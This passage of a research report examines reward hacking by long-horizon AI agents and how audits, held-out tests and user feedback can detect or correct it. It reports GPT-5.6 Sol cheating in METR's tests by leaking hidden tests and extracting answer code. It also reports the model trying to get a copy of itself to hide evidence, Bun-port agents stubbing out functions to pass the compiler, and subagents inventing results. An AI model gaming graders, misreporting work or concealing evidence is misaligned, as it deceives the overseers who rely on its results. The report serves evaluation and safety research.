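λ‖Ph‖² > h · g.

The right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training increases accepted errors, and the left-hand side is the rate at which the correction reduces them. In the example, λ must exceed about 5.6. If h points in almost the same direction as g, Ph is tiny and even a strong correction has little effect. This happens when almost any change that makes outputs pass more often also produces more errors.

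The theorem also limits the hacked share q over a longer stretch of training:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

D is an upper limit on how strongly ordinary training pushes towards errors, and κ measures how effective the correction remains. The influence of the initial hacked share fades over time, but some errors can persist. If D is 0.8 and λκ is 2, the limit on the hacked share approaches 10%, and doubling λκ lowers it to 5%.

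These guarantees require exact gradients and audits that cover every accepted error the policy might produce. They can also fail if the grader rejects some correct work, because accepted correct outputs can then become more common while correct outputs overall become rarer.

### Auditing a quarter of the answers

In practice, developers would audit only some of the accepted outputs. If they audit a random quarter, they can count each error they find four times. On average, this gives the same correction as a full audit, though any single update may be far off.

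Moya and colleagues tested this in their experiment with copied hints, where ordinary training had reduced correctness from 30.5% to 2.2%. The table gives correctness after the same 20 rounds of training with each correction, averaged over five runs.

| Accepted answers audited | Simple correction | Projected correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| Half | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| A quarter | 96.1% | 95.2% |

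With a quarter of the accepted answers audited, the projected correction needed an average of 72 audits per run instead of about 293. Both corrections prevented the collapse in every run. The projection mainly sped up learning. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projected correction and 65.6% with the simple one, but the simple correction had caught up by the end.

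The task was unusually easy to audit. A script could check every answer against the correct one, so audits took no effort and were never wrong. Nearly all the errors the grader accepted were probably copied hints, so each one an audit found also trained the policy against the rest. But a long program can be wrong in hundreds of unrelated ways, and penalizing one that loses records may do nothing about one that leaks passwords. Nobody has tested whether a few dozen audits would be enough for long programs.

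### The cost of auditing long work

Suppose the grader has passed 1,000 long episodes, and an expert needs 16 hours to audit each one. Auditing 5% of them takes 50 × 16 = 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. Auditing 25%, as in the experiment, takes 4,000 hours.

Fifty audits are enough for a rough estimate of the hacked share. If ten of them find an error, the best estimate is 20%, and the true figure is probably between 10% and 34%. If none of them finds one, the hacked share could still be almost 6%. A particular error that occurs in 1% of accepted outputs will be absent from all 50 audited outputs about 60% of the time.

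The same number of audits is less useful for training. If the grader wrongly accepts 10 of 64 attempts at a task, an audit of 5% of the accepted outputs misses all ten about 60% of the time. When the audit finds one, the correction counts it 20 times, so a single odd program can have a large effect on the update.

Sixteen hours may not be enough for a sound audit either. The expert would have to read 3,750 lines an hour to cover all 60,000, so in practice they would run the engine, try to break it and read selected parts. Missing errors at random would weaken the correction but leave it in the right direction on average. But if the expert always misses the same kind of error, that kind goes uncorrected, as it did with the original grader.

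Robotics has a similar problem. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways to judge robots' behaviour and found that a high score tends to be weaker evidence of success at the task when verdicts are cheaper, earlier and more frequent. Human verdicts are closest to the intended task but expensive and infrequent, so researchers often use them to train a cheaper grader. Fifty audits would provide very little training data for such a grader, since Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance.

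Developers can learn more from each audit by choosing which outputs to check. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, a method that hands control of a robot to a person when the situation is unfamiliar or failure looks likely, within a fixed budget of interventions. A developer could similarly audit 15% of the 200 most suspicious programs and 2.5% of the other 800, which again makes 50 audits. To avoid bias in the correction, every accepted output must have a known, nonzero chance of being audited, and each error found must be weighted by the inverse of that chance. This includes outputs that look ordinary, because they may contain errors that nobody suspects.

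### Waiting for bad work to fail

Real use also provides information that the grader lacks, and it requires no auditors. Some people who discuss automating research think this solves most of the problem. They argue that code written to cheat on its tests doesn't do its job, and that someone eventually notices. Similarly, a company with a bad head of marketing will run short of new customers even if nobody there can judge a marketing plan. On this view, the exceptions are things like bridges, which may fail only years later, with terrible consequences.

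One version of the argument needs almost no expert judgment. An investor gives an agent $100,000 and promises a reward if the account later yields $1 billion. The investor then waits another year before paying, while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal. If the agent can plan that far ahead and wants the reward, it has a reason to do work that both produces the money and passes the review.

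This works as an incentive for an agent that is already capable, but it is a poor way to train one. If each round of training took three weeks of work and a year of waiting, the model would get fewer than ten updates in a decade. By the time a verdict arrived, the developer would probably have replaced the model that did the work.

The results would also be scarce. Reinforcement learning may compare 64 attempts at the same task, but a company that needs one database engine won't run its business on 64 of them. It will pick one, probably the one with the best grade, and never learn how the other 63 would have done.

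Even a clear result can be hard to explain. If customers leave after eight months, the cause could be lost records, a price rise or a new competitor. If the cause was lost records, somebody still has to trace the loss to one decision among the thousands the agent made. *The Verification Horizon* lists this problem, known as credit assignment, among the open questions for long tasks and for groups of agents working together.

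People who trust in eventual feedback argue that an agent may not need to train on year-long tasks to succeed at them, just as humans reached the moon without first training on moon landings. If skills from shorter tasks carry over, a few late evaluations might be enough. The disagreement is partly about how well agents generalize. But a delayed reward still gives the agent no reason to avoid faults that will appear after the reward is given.

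### What users' replies contain

Users' replies arrive much sooner than business results. The Qwen team collected 125,528 records of senior engineers at its own company working with a coding assistant. A language model labelled the user's reaction in each reply as positive, negative or neutral. It had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt.

Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. A neutral reaction is weak evidence of good work, since satisfied users and users who haven't noticed a fault both move on to the next request. Complaints were much clearer, and the labelling model was highly confident in 81.8% of its negative labels, compared with 18.7% of its neutral ones.

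The team then trained a model on these records in three ways. Plain fine-tuning taught the model to imitate everything the assistant had done. A second method gave slightly more weight to work users had approved and slightly less to work they had rejected. The third, Span-KTO, made the model more likely to produce approved stretches of work and less likely to produce rejected ones, and taught it to imitate the neutral ones.

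Span-KTO scored highest on all five benchmarks. Its largest gain over plain fine-tuning was on Aone-bench, an internal set of software tasks, where it scored 28.1% compared with 14.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 59.8% compared with 54.2%. These figures compare two ways of using the same records, so they don't show how much the model improved over its starting point.

Rejected work was still useful for training. When the team left it out of the training data altogether, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Work that ends in a complaint may still contain a lot of competent code.

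The study is good evidence that ordinary replies contain information developers can train on, but weaker evidence that these replies protect against reward hacking. The users' reactions came from past conversations, so the policy had no chance to learn over many rounds how to please users without helping them. The benchmarks mostly measured whether code passes tests or follows instructions, so they could have missed the same hidden faults that other graders miss.

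### Faults noticed at once and faults noticed late

Most complaints in the Qwen team's records were about things users could see right away. Execution errors accounted for 56.6% of them and misunderstandings for 21.1%. One user couldn't find the delete button on a page. Another got an error message because a required software module was missing. Others asked the assistant to undo a colour change they hadn't requested.

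Half of the conversations ended within three rounds and 90% within eight, so the records contain little about how the code held up later. Experts can foresee some later problems. For example, one engineer rejected a database design and asked for the data to be divided differently. But this depends on the user reading the design and knowing what to look for.

For the invented database engine, the delays might look like this:

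| Fault | What exposes it | When customers would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| The engine doesn't start | The first run | At once |
| A common query returns the wrong rows | A comparison with known data | Within days |
| Saved records disappear in a power failure | A power failure | After months |
| The code is too tangled to extend | The next major feature | After a year or more |
| Outsiders can read passwords | An attack or a security review | Possibly never |

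Having many users shortens some of these delays. If each customer has one power failure a year on average, a single customer has about an 8% chance of having one in the first month, but among 1,000 customers, about 80 would. The argument from eventual feedback is therefore much stronger for a widely used product than for software written for one company.

Scale helps less when a fault leaves no obvious trace. An engine that corrupts one record in a million and stores 10,000 records a day will damage its first record after about 100 days. The customer may not open that record for years, and may then blame a typing error. Training on customers' reactions would mostly teach an agent to avoid the faults near the top of the table.

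### Tests kept out of training

A held-out test can be a cheap, partial audit if its errors differ from the training grader's. Setting aside 400 of the 2,000 database tests would expose an engine that had memorized the answers to the other 1,600. A new test that cuts the power would be needed to expose the engine that keeps data only in memory. It could check all 1,000 accepted programs for little more than the cost of computer time.

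If the test is sound, a failure proves that the program is wrong, but a pass rules out only one kind of error, so developers still need some full audits. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 programs fail the power test. Experts then audit 50 of the remaining 850 and find errors in five. That suggests the test caught most of the faulty programs but missed about 85, for a hacked share of roughly 23.5%.

Developers could also train on the results of the held-out test, which would then work like an audit that always covers the same part of the errors. Moya and colleagues simulated such fixed audits with a small neural network. Accepted errors remained common at the end of training when the audits covered only a small part of them, but almost disappeared when coverage was broader. So training on the power test would probably make durable engines more common but might do little about leaked passwords.

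Developers who train on a held-out test need another check that they use only for measurement. Even picking the saved version of a policy with the best held-out score applies some optimization pressure, though far less than training does.

Feedback from real use can supply new tests of this kind. Once a customer reports that records vanished in a power failure, developers can reproduce the loss and run the same test on every engine the policy writes, including the 63 attempts that nobody deployed. The first report may take months to arrive, but each later test takes minutes and identifies a specific fault. Late feedback is therefore more useful for improving graders than as a direct reward. This approach works only for failures that somebody notices, reports and can reproduce.

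## What a high grade shows about a long-horizon agent

If one of the database engines passes 98% of its tests, the company wants to know whether the engine is safe to run. An evaluator, who measures what AI models can do, wants to know how much skill the grade reflects. A forecaster wants to know whether similar agents will soon handle jobs that take people a year. Each of these questions needs its own evidence.

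| Claim | Evidence it needs | For the database engine |
|---|---|---|
| The output passed | Proof that the complete, unaltered grader ran on the final version | Logs of all 2,000 tests from a clean machine |
| The output is correct | Checks that make different mistakes from the grader, and the number of attempts behind the result | A power-cut test, a security review, an expert audit |
| The agent will be correct on longer or less checkable work | Independently checked results from work of that length and kind, including the failures | Audits of several finished projects of similar size |

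### From passing to being correct

How strongly a pass suggests that the work is correct depends on the false-accept rate, how often the agent succeeds, and how many attempts someone made before reporting a success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of selective reporting with AI-written research papers. A developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many of them to conferences, and announce only the acceptances.

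Conference reviewing is noisy enough that a developer who submits many weak papers can get one accepted, which is best-of-n selection with the reviewers as the grader. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

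Outsiders often can't check how a result came about. Ding and colleagues examined 24 autonomous research systems and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% had any reported method for checking that their findings were new.

Predicting how reliably an agent will do future work requires a track record. If experts audit three of its month-long projects and find all three correct, the agent may still be unreliable, because an agent that succeeds only 37% of the time would produce that result one time in 20. An agent that succeeds 74% of the time would get ten out of ten correct about as often. Few people have audited even three projects of that length by the same agent, so most forecasts rely on shorter tasks with automatic graders.

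### One model with three time horizons

Many of these forecasts use the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person, and the agent may need far less time. To estimate the horizon, evaluators run the agent on tasks of many lengths, fit a curve to its success rate, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

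METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

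| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is almost seven weeks of full-time work, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years.

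A small change in scoring can have such a large effect because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks when cheating counts as failure. If the success rate falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles, it reaches 50% at about 12 hours. If counting cheating as success raises those rates to 80% and 65%, the success rate doesn't fall to 50% until 64 hours, four times the length of the longest task.

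None of the three methods isolates what the model can do honestly. Scoring cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. It can also overrate the model, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. If models cheat more when honest work is harder, as Thaman's results suggest, the remaining attempts are also ones where honest work was unusually easy. The 270-hour figure counts cheating as success, so it measures how well the model can pass by any means.

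These differences can shift a forecast by more than a year. If, for illustration, horizons double every four months and a month of work is 167 hours, agents starting from 11.3 hours would reach a month-long horizon in about 16 months. Starting from 71 hours, they would need 5 months, and starting from 270 hours, they would already be there. Even under METR's usual scoring, the confidence interval gives a range of 8 to 20 months.

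If newer models cheat more often and evaluators catch only some of it, the measured horizon will grow faster than the models' ability to do the tasks without cheating. The horizon also describes only the kind of task in the test set, which for METR is automatically graded software work. Extending it to a month of research requires assuming that agents are equally good at work nobody can grade automatically.

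METR based its overall judgment on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, rather than on the horizon. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

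### Two research papers and their reviewers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that has no reliable automatic grader. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. An agent worked on each question without seeing the original paper and wrote its own, which researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed as if it were a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors for experiments.

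The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first ideas similar to their own early approaches. The agents also did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments.

The agents lacked judgment about which experiments would answer the question. They tried their ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data, gave up when the results were weak, and drew broad conclusions from the failures. The agent working on table data discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

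In the study, both automatic reviewers and experts assessed the agents' work. Throughout both projects, a separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts, given only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the experts later raised, for instance that a negative result for six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out all others. But it mixed the serious faults with many minor ones and mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Another automatic reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

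This is some evidence that a model can recognize bad research, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. To test whether the automatic reviews could serve as a grader, researchers would have to include good papers too.

The agents' response to the reviews shows a risk of using reviews in training. When a reviewer challenged the basis of the study, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but left the basis unchanged. If a reviewer gave higher grades for such changes, training would teach the policy to write heavily qualified papers with little content.

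METR's 2025 review of working code showed a milder version of the same gap, because the experts' objections were about qualities that the tests did not measure.

The study is limited to two questions, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers and are co-authors of the study. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The researchers repeated the table-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find data with natural changes, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for scaling up its solution and writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models, and the result may not hold for long.

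Before the experiment, the researchers asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Of the eleven who answered a question about technical problems, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but this did not happen. The median collaborator gave the papers a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". So even people who study these systems underestimated the agents' engineering, and that engineering was little evidence of the quality of the research.

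### Half a million lines in 11 days

A much larger project went far better. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of the model running at peak. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the project's success.

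The result was unusually easy to check, partly because Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript, which both versions of Bun can run, so the same tests worked before and after the translation. On one Linux system, the suite ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. That is about 113 tests per 1,000 lines of the original program, compared with 1.2 visible tests per 1,000 lines in SpecBench's largest tasks. The comparison is rough because tests vary in size, but the difference is very large.

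The agents also had a complete reference in the Zig version, which they could check for almost any question about what a piece of code should do. Sumner asked for a close translation with few changes in behaviour. The Rust compiler rejects many kinds of memory error, and two separate copies of the model reviewed each change. These reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner monitored the process for most of the 11 days, read much of the code, and confirmed that the tests were really running.

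Even so, when Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they took a shortcut by replacing functions that had errors with empty ones, which the compiler accepts. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The compiler alone would have been a poor grader, but an empty function would probably fail some of the 60,000 tests.

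All the tests passed on six platforms before Sumner merged the new version. He has since counted 19 regressions, things that worked before the translation and then broke, and reports that the team has fixed them all. One occurred because an agent had left a temporary value in the code that stores file names. This cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Several other regressions came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently.

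Outside evidence partly supports his account. Sumner reports that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the translated version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison found an officially unreleased Bun version number in his own copy (Willison, 2026), as one would expect if Sumner is right. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, ran the same memory test on both versions. The old one crossed a limit of 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the new one stayed near 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds.

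*Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) summarizes a less favourable finding, a bug report from May about a function that could leave references to memory that was no longer valid, in a part of the code where Rust is supposed to prevent this. The summary comes from a personal website, and developers noted that the fault appears only in specific circumstances. The bug still shows that the compiler's guarantees depend on programmers correctly marking the code it can't check.

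The first full release with the translated code, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, Sumner published *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) under his first name. It lists 202 fixed issues, and he labels at least eight of them as regressions from version 1.4.0. For example, some web requests timed out too early, and some downloads could lose their final part. He doesn't say whether the translation caused these faults, and version 1.4 also added many new features. Ordinary updates to Bun break things too. Version 1.4.1, for instance, introduced a fault that the next release fixed.

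In this case, a perfect test result was good evidence of a usable program, and the known faults were mostly in conditions that the tests did not reach. The supervised C compiler in SpecBench, which also had an established test suite, did better than the benchmark's other compilers, possibly for similar reasons. But the Bun port is a single success, and people are more likely to publish successes than failures. It is also weak evidence about whether the agents could have designed Bun, because the original developers had already made nearly all of the design decisions. The port would be encouraging if the company in the database example wanted to translate an existing engine with a large test suite, but much less so if it wanted to build a new one.

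### Trained habits and limited ability

An agent's failure can reflect inability or exploitation, as with the SpecBench programs. One way to tell the difference is to ask for honest work and see what changes. The agents translating Bun stopped writing empty functions after their instructions changed, so they had already been able to translate them. Instructions helped much less in the research projects. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time early and later ignored them. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which the agents could have checked at any time.

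Kirgis and colleagues searched the records for reward hacking and found no significant case. The agents tended to drop attractive claims and report dull negative results instead. In five cases, subordinate agents invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught all five. Earlier trial runs without extended reasoning had produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing. This suggests that the papers failed mainly because of limited judgment and poor use of long instructions.

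Grader-based training may still have contributed less directly. An agent trained mostly on tasks with a definite answer gets little practice choosing a question or deciding when to start again. The problem would then be a gap in what graders reward, rather than the agent exploiting their errors. The study has no comparison that could test this explanation.

GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's tests looks much more like exploitation. Extracting an answer from hidden source code takes skill, but it earns the grade without the intended work. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described models that oversell their work when it is hard to check. Training could also explain this behaviour, because admitting a fault that the grader can't see can only lower the grade. But an agent that fails to notice its mistakes would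 oversell its work too.

To separate the causes, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different graders and then audit them on long tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues made a similar comparison with small models and short answers, and found that a weaker judge led to more exploitation. Nobody has published an equivalent for agents that work for weeks, so the share of their failures caused by grader-based training is unknown.

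A fall in detected cheating would not necessarily mean that models were cheating less. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models showed far fewer problems, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

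### Checks that raise confidence in long work

The most useful check depends on the kind of work. More evidence supports the suggestions below for software than those for research, and for work that takes weeks, all of them are inferences.

| Kind of work | Checks that add the most | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Translating an existing program | The old program's tests, both versions run on the same real inputs, gradual release | Rare conditions, very large inputs, security |
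| Building new software from a specification | Unseen tests that combine features, stress tests of the whole program, expert audits of a sample | Unwritten requirements, how easily people can extend the code |
| Making software faster | The speed and output of the complete application | Inputs that nobody measured |
| Research and long reports | Review by people who know the question, reruns from the raw data, checks of key claims against their sources | Whether other methods would have given a different answer |

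Users can learn a lot by asking where the tests came from. Bun's tests existed before the translation began, and the people who wrote them had no reason to make it look successful. Tests that an agent writes for its own program are weaker evidence. It also helps to ask how many attempts the developer made and whether anyone has run the program under realistic load. A gradual release limits the damage from faults that appear only in real use, if users can return to the old version. It is less suitable for a program that stores passwords or controls machinery, where the first failure may do too much harm.

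Evaluators can report, as METR does, how the result changes depending on how they treat cheating. They should spend most of their auditing time on passes in the longest tasks, because a few of those passes can change the estimated horizon by days or weeks. To test whether automatic reviewers can tell good work from bad in areas such as research, evaluators could also give them a mix of both and compare their verdicts with those of experts.

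Forecasters can reasonably use time horizons to predict progress on software tasks with strong tests, as long as their predicted dates reflect the full uncertainty. For open-ended research, they need a separate record of expert verdicts on projects of increasing length. Kirgis and colleagues have supplied the first entries, but two rejected papers are far too few to estimate a trend.
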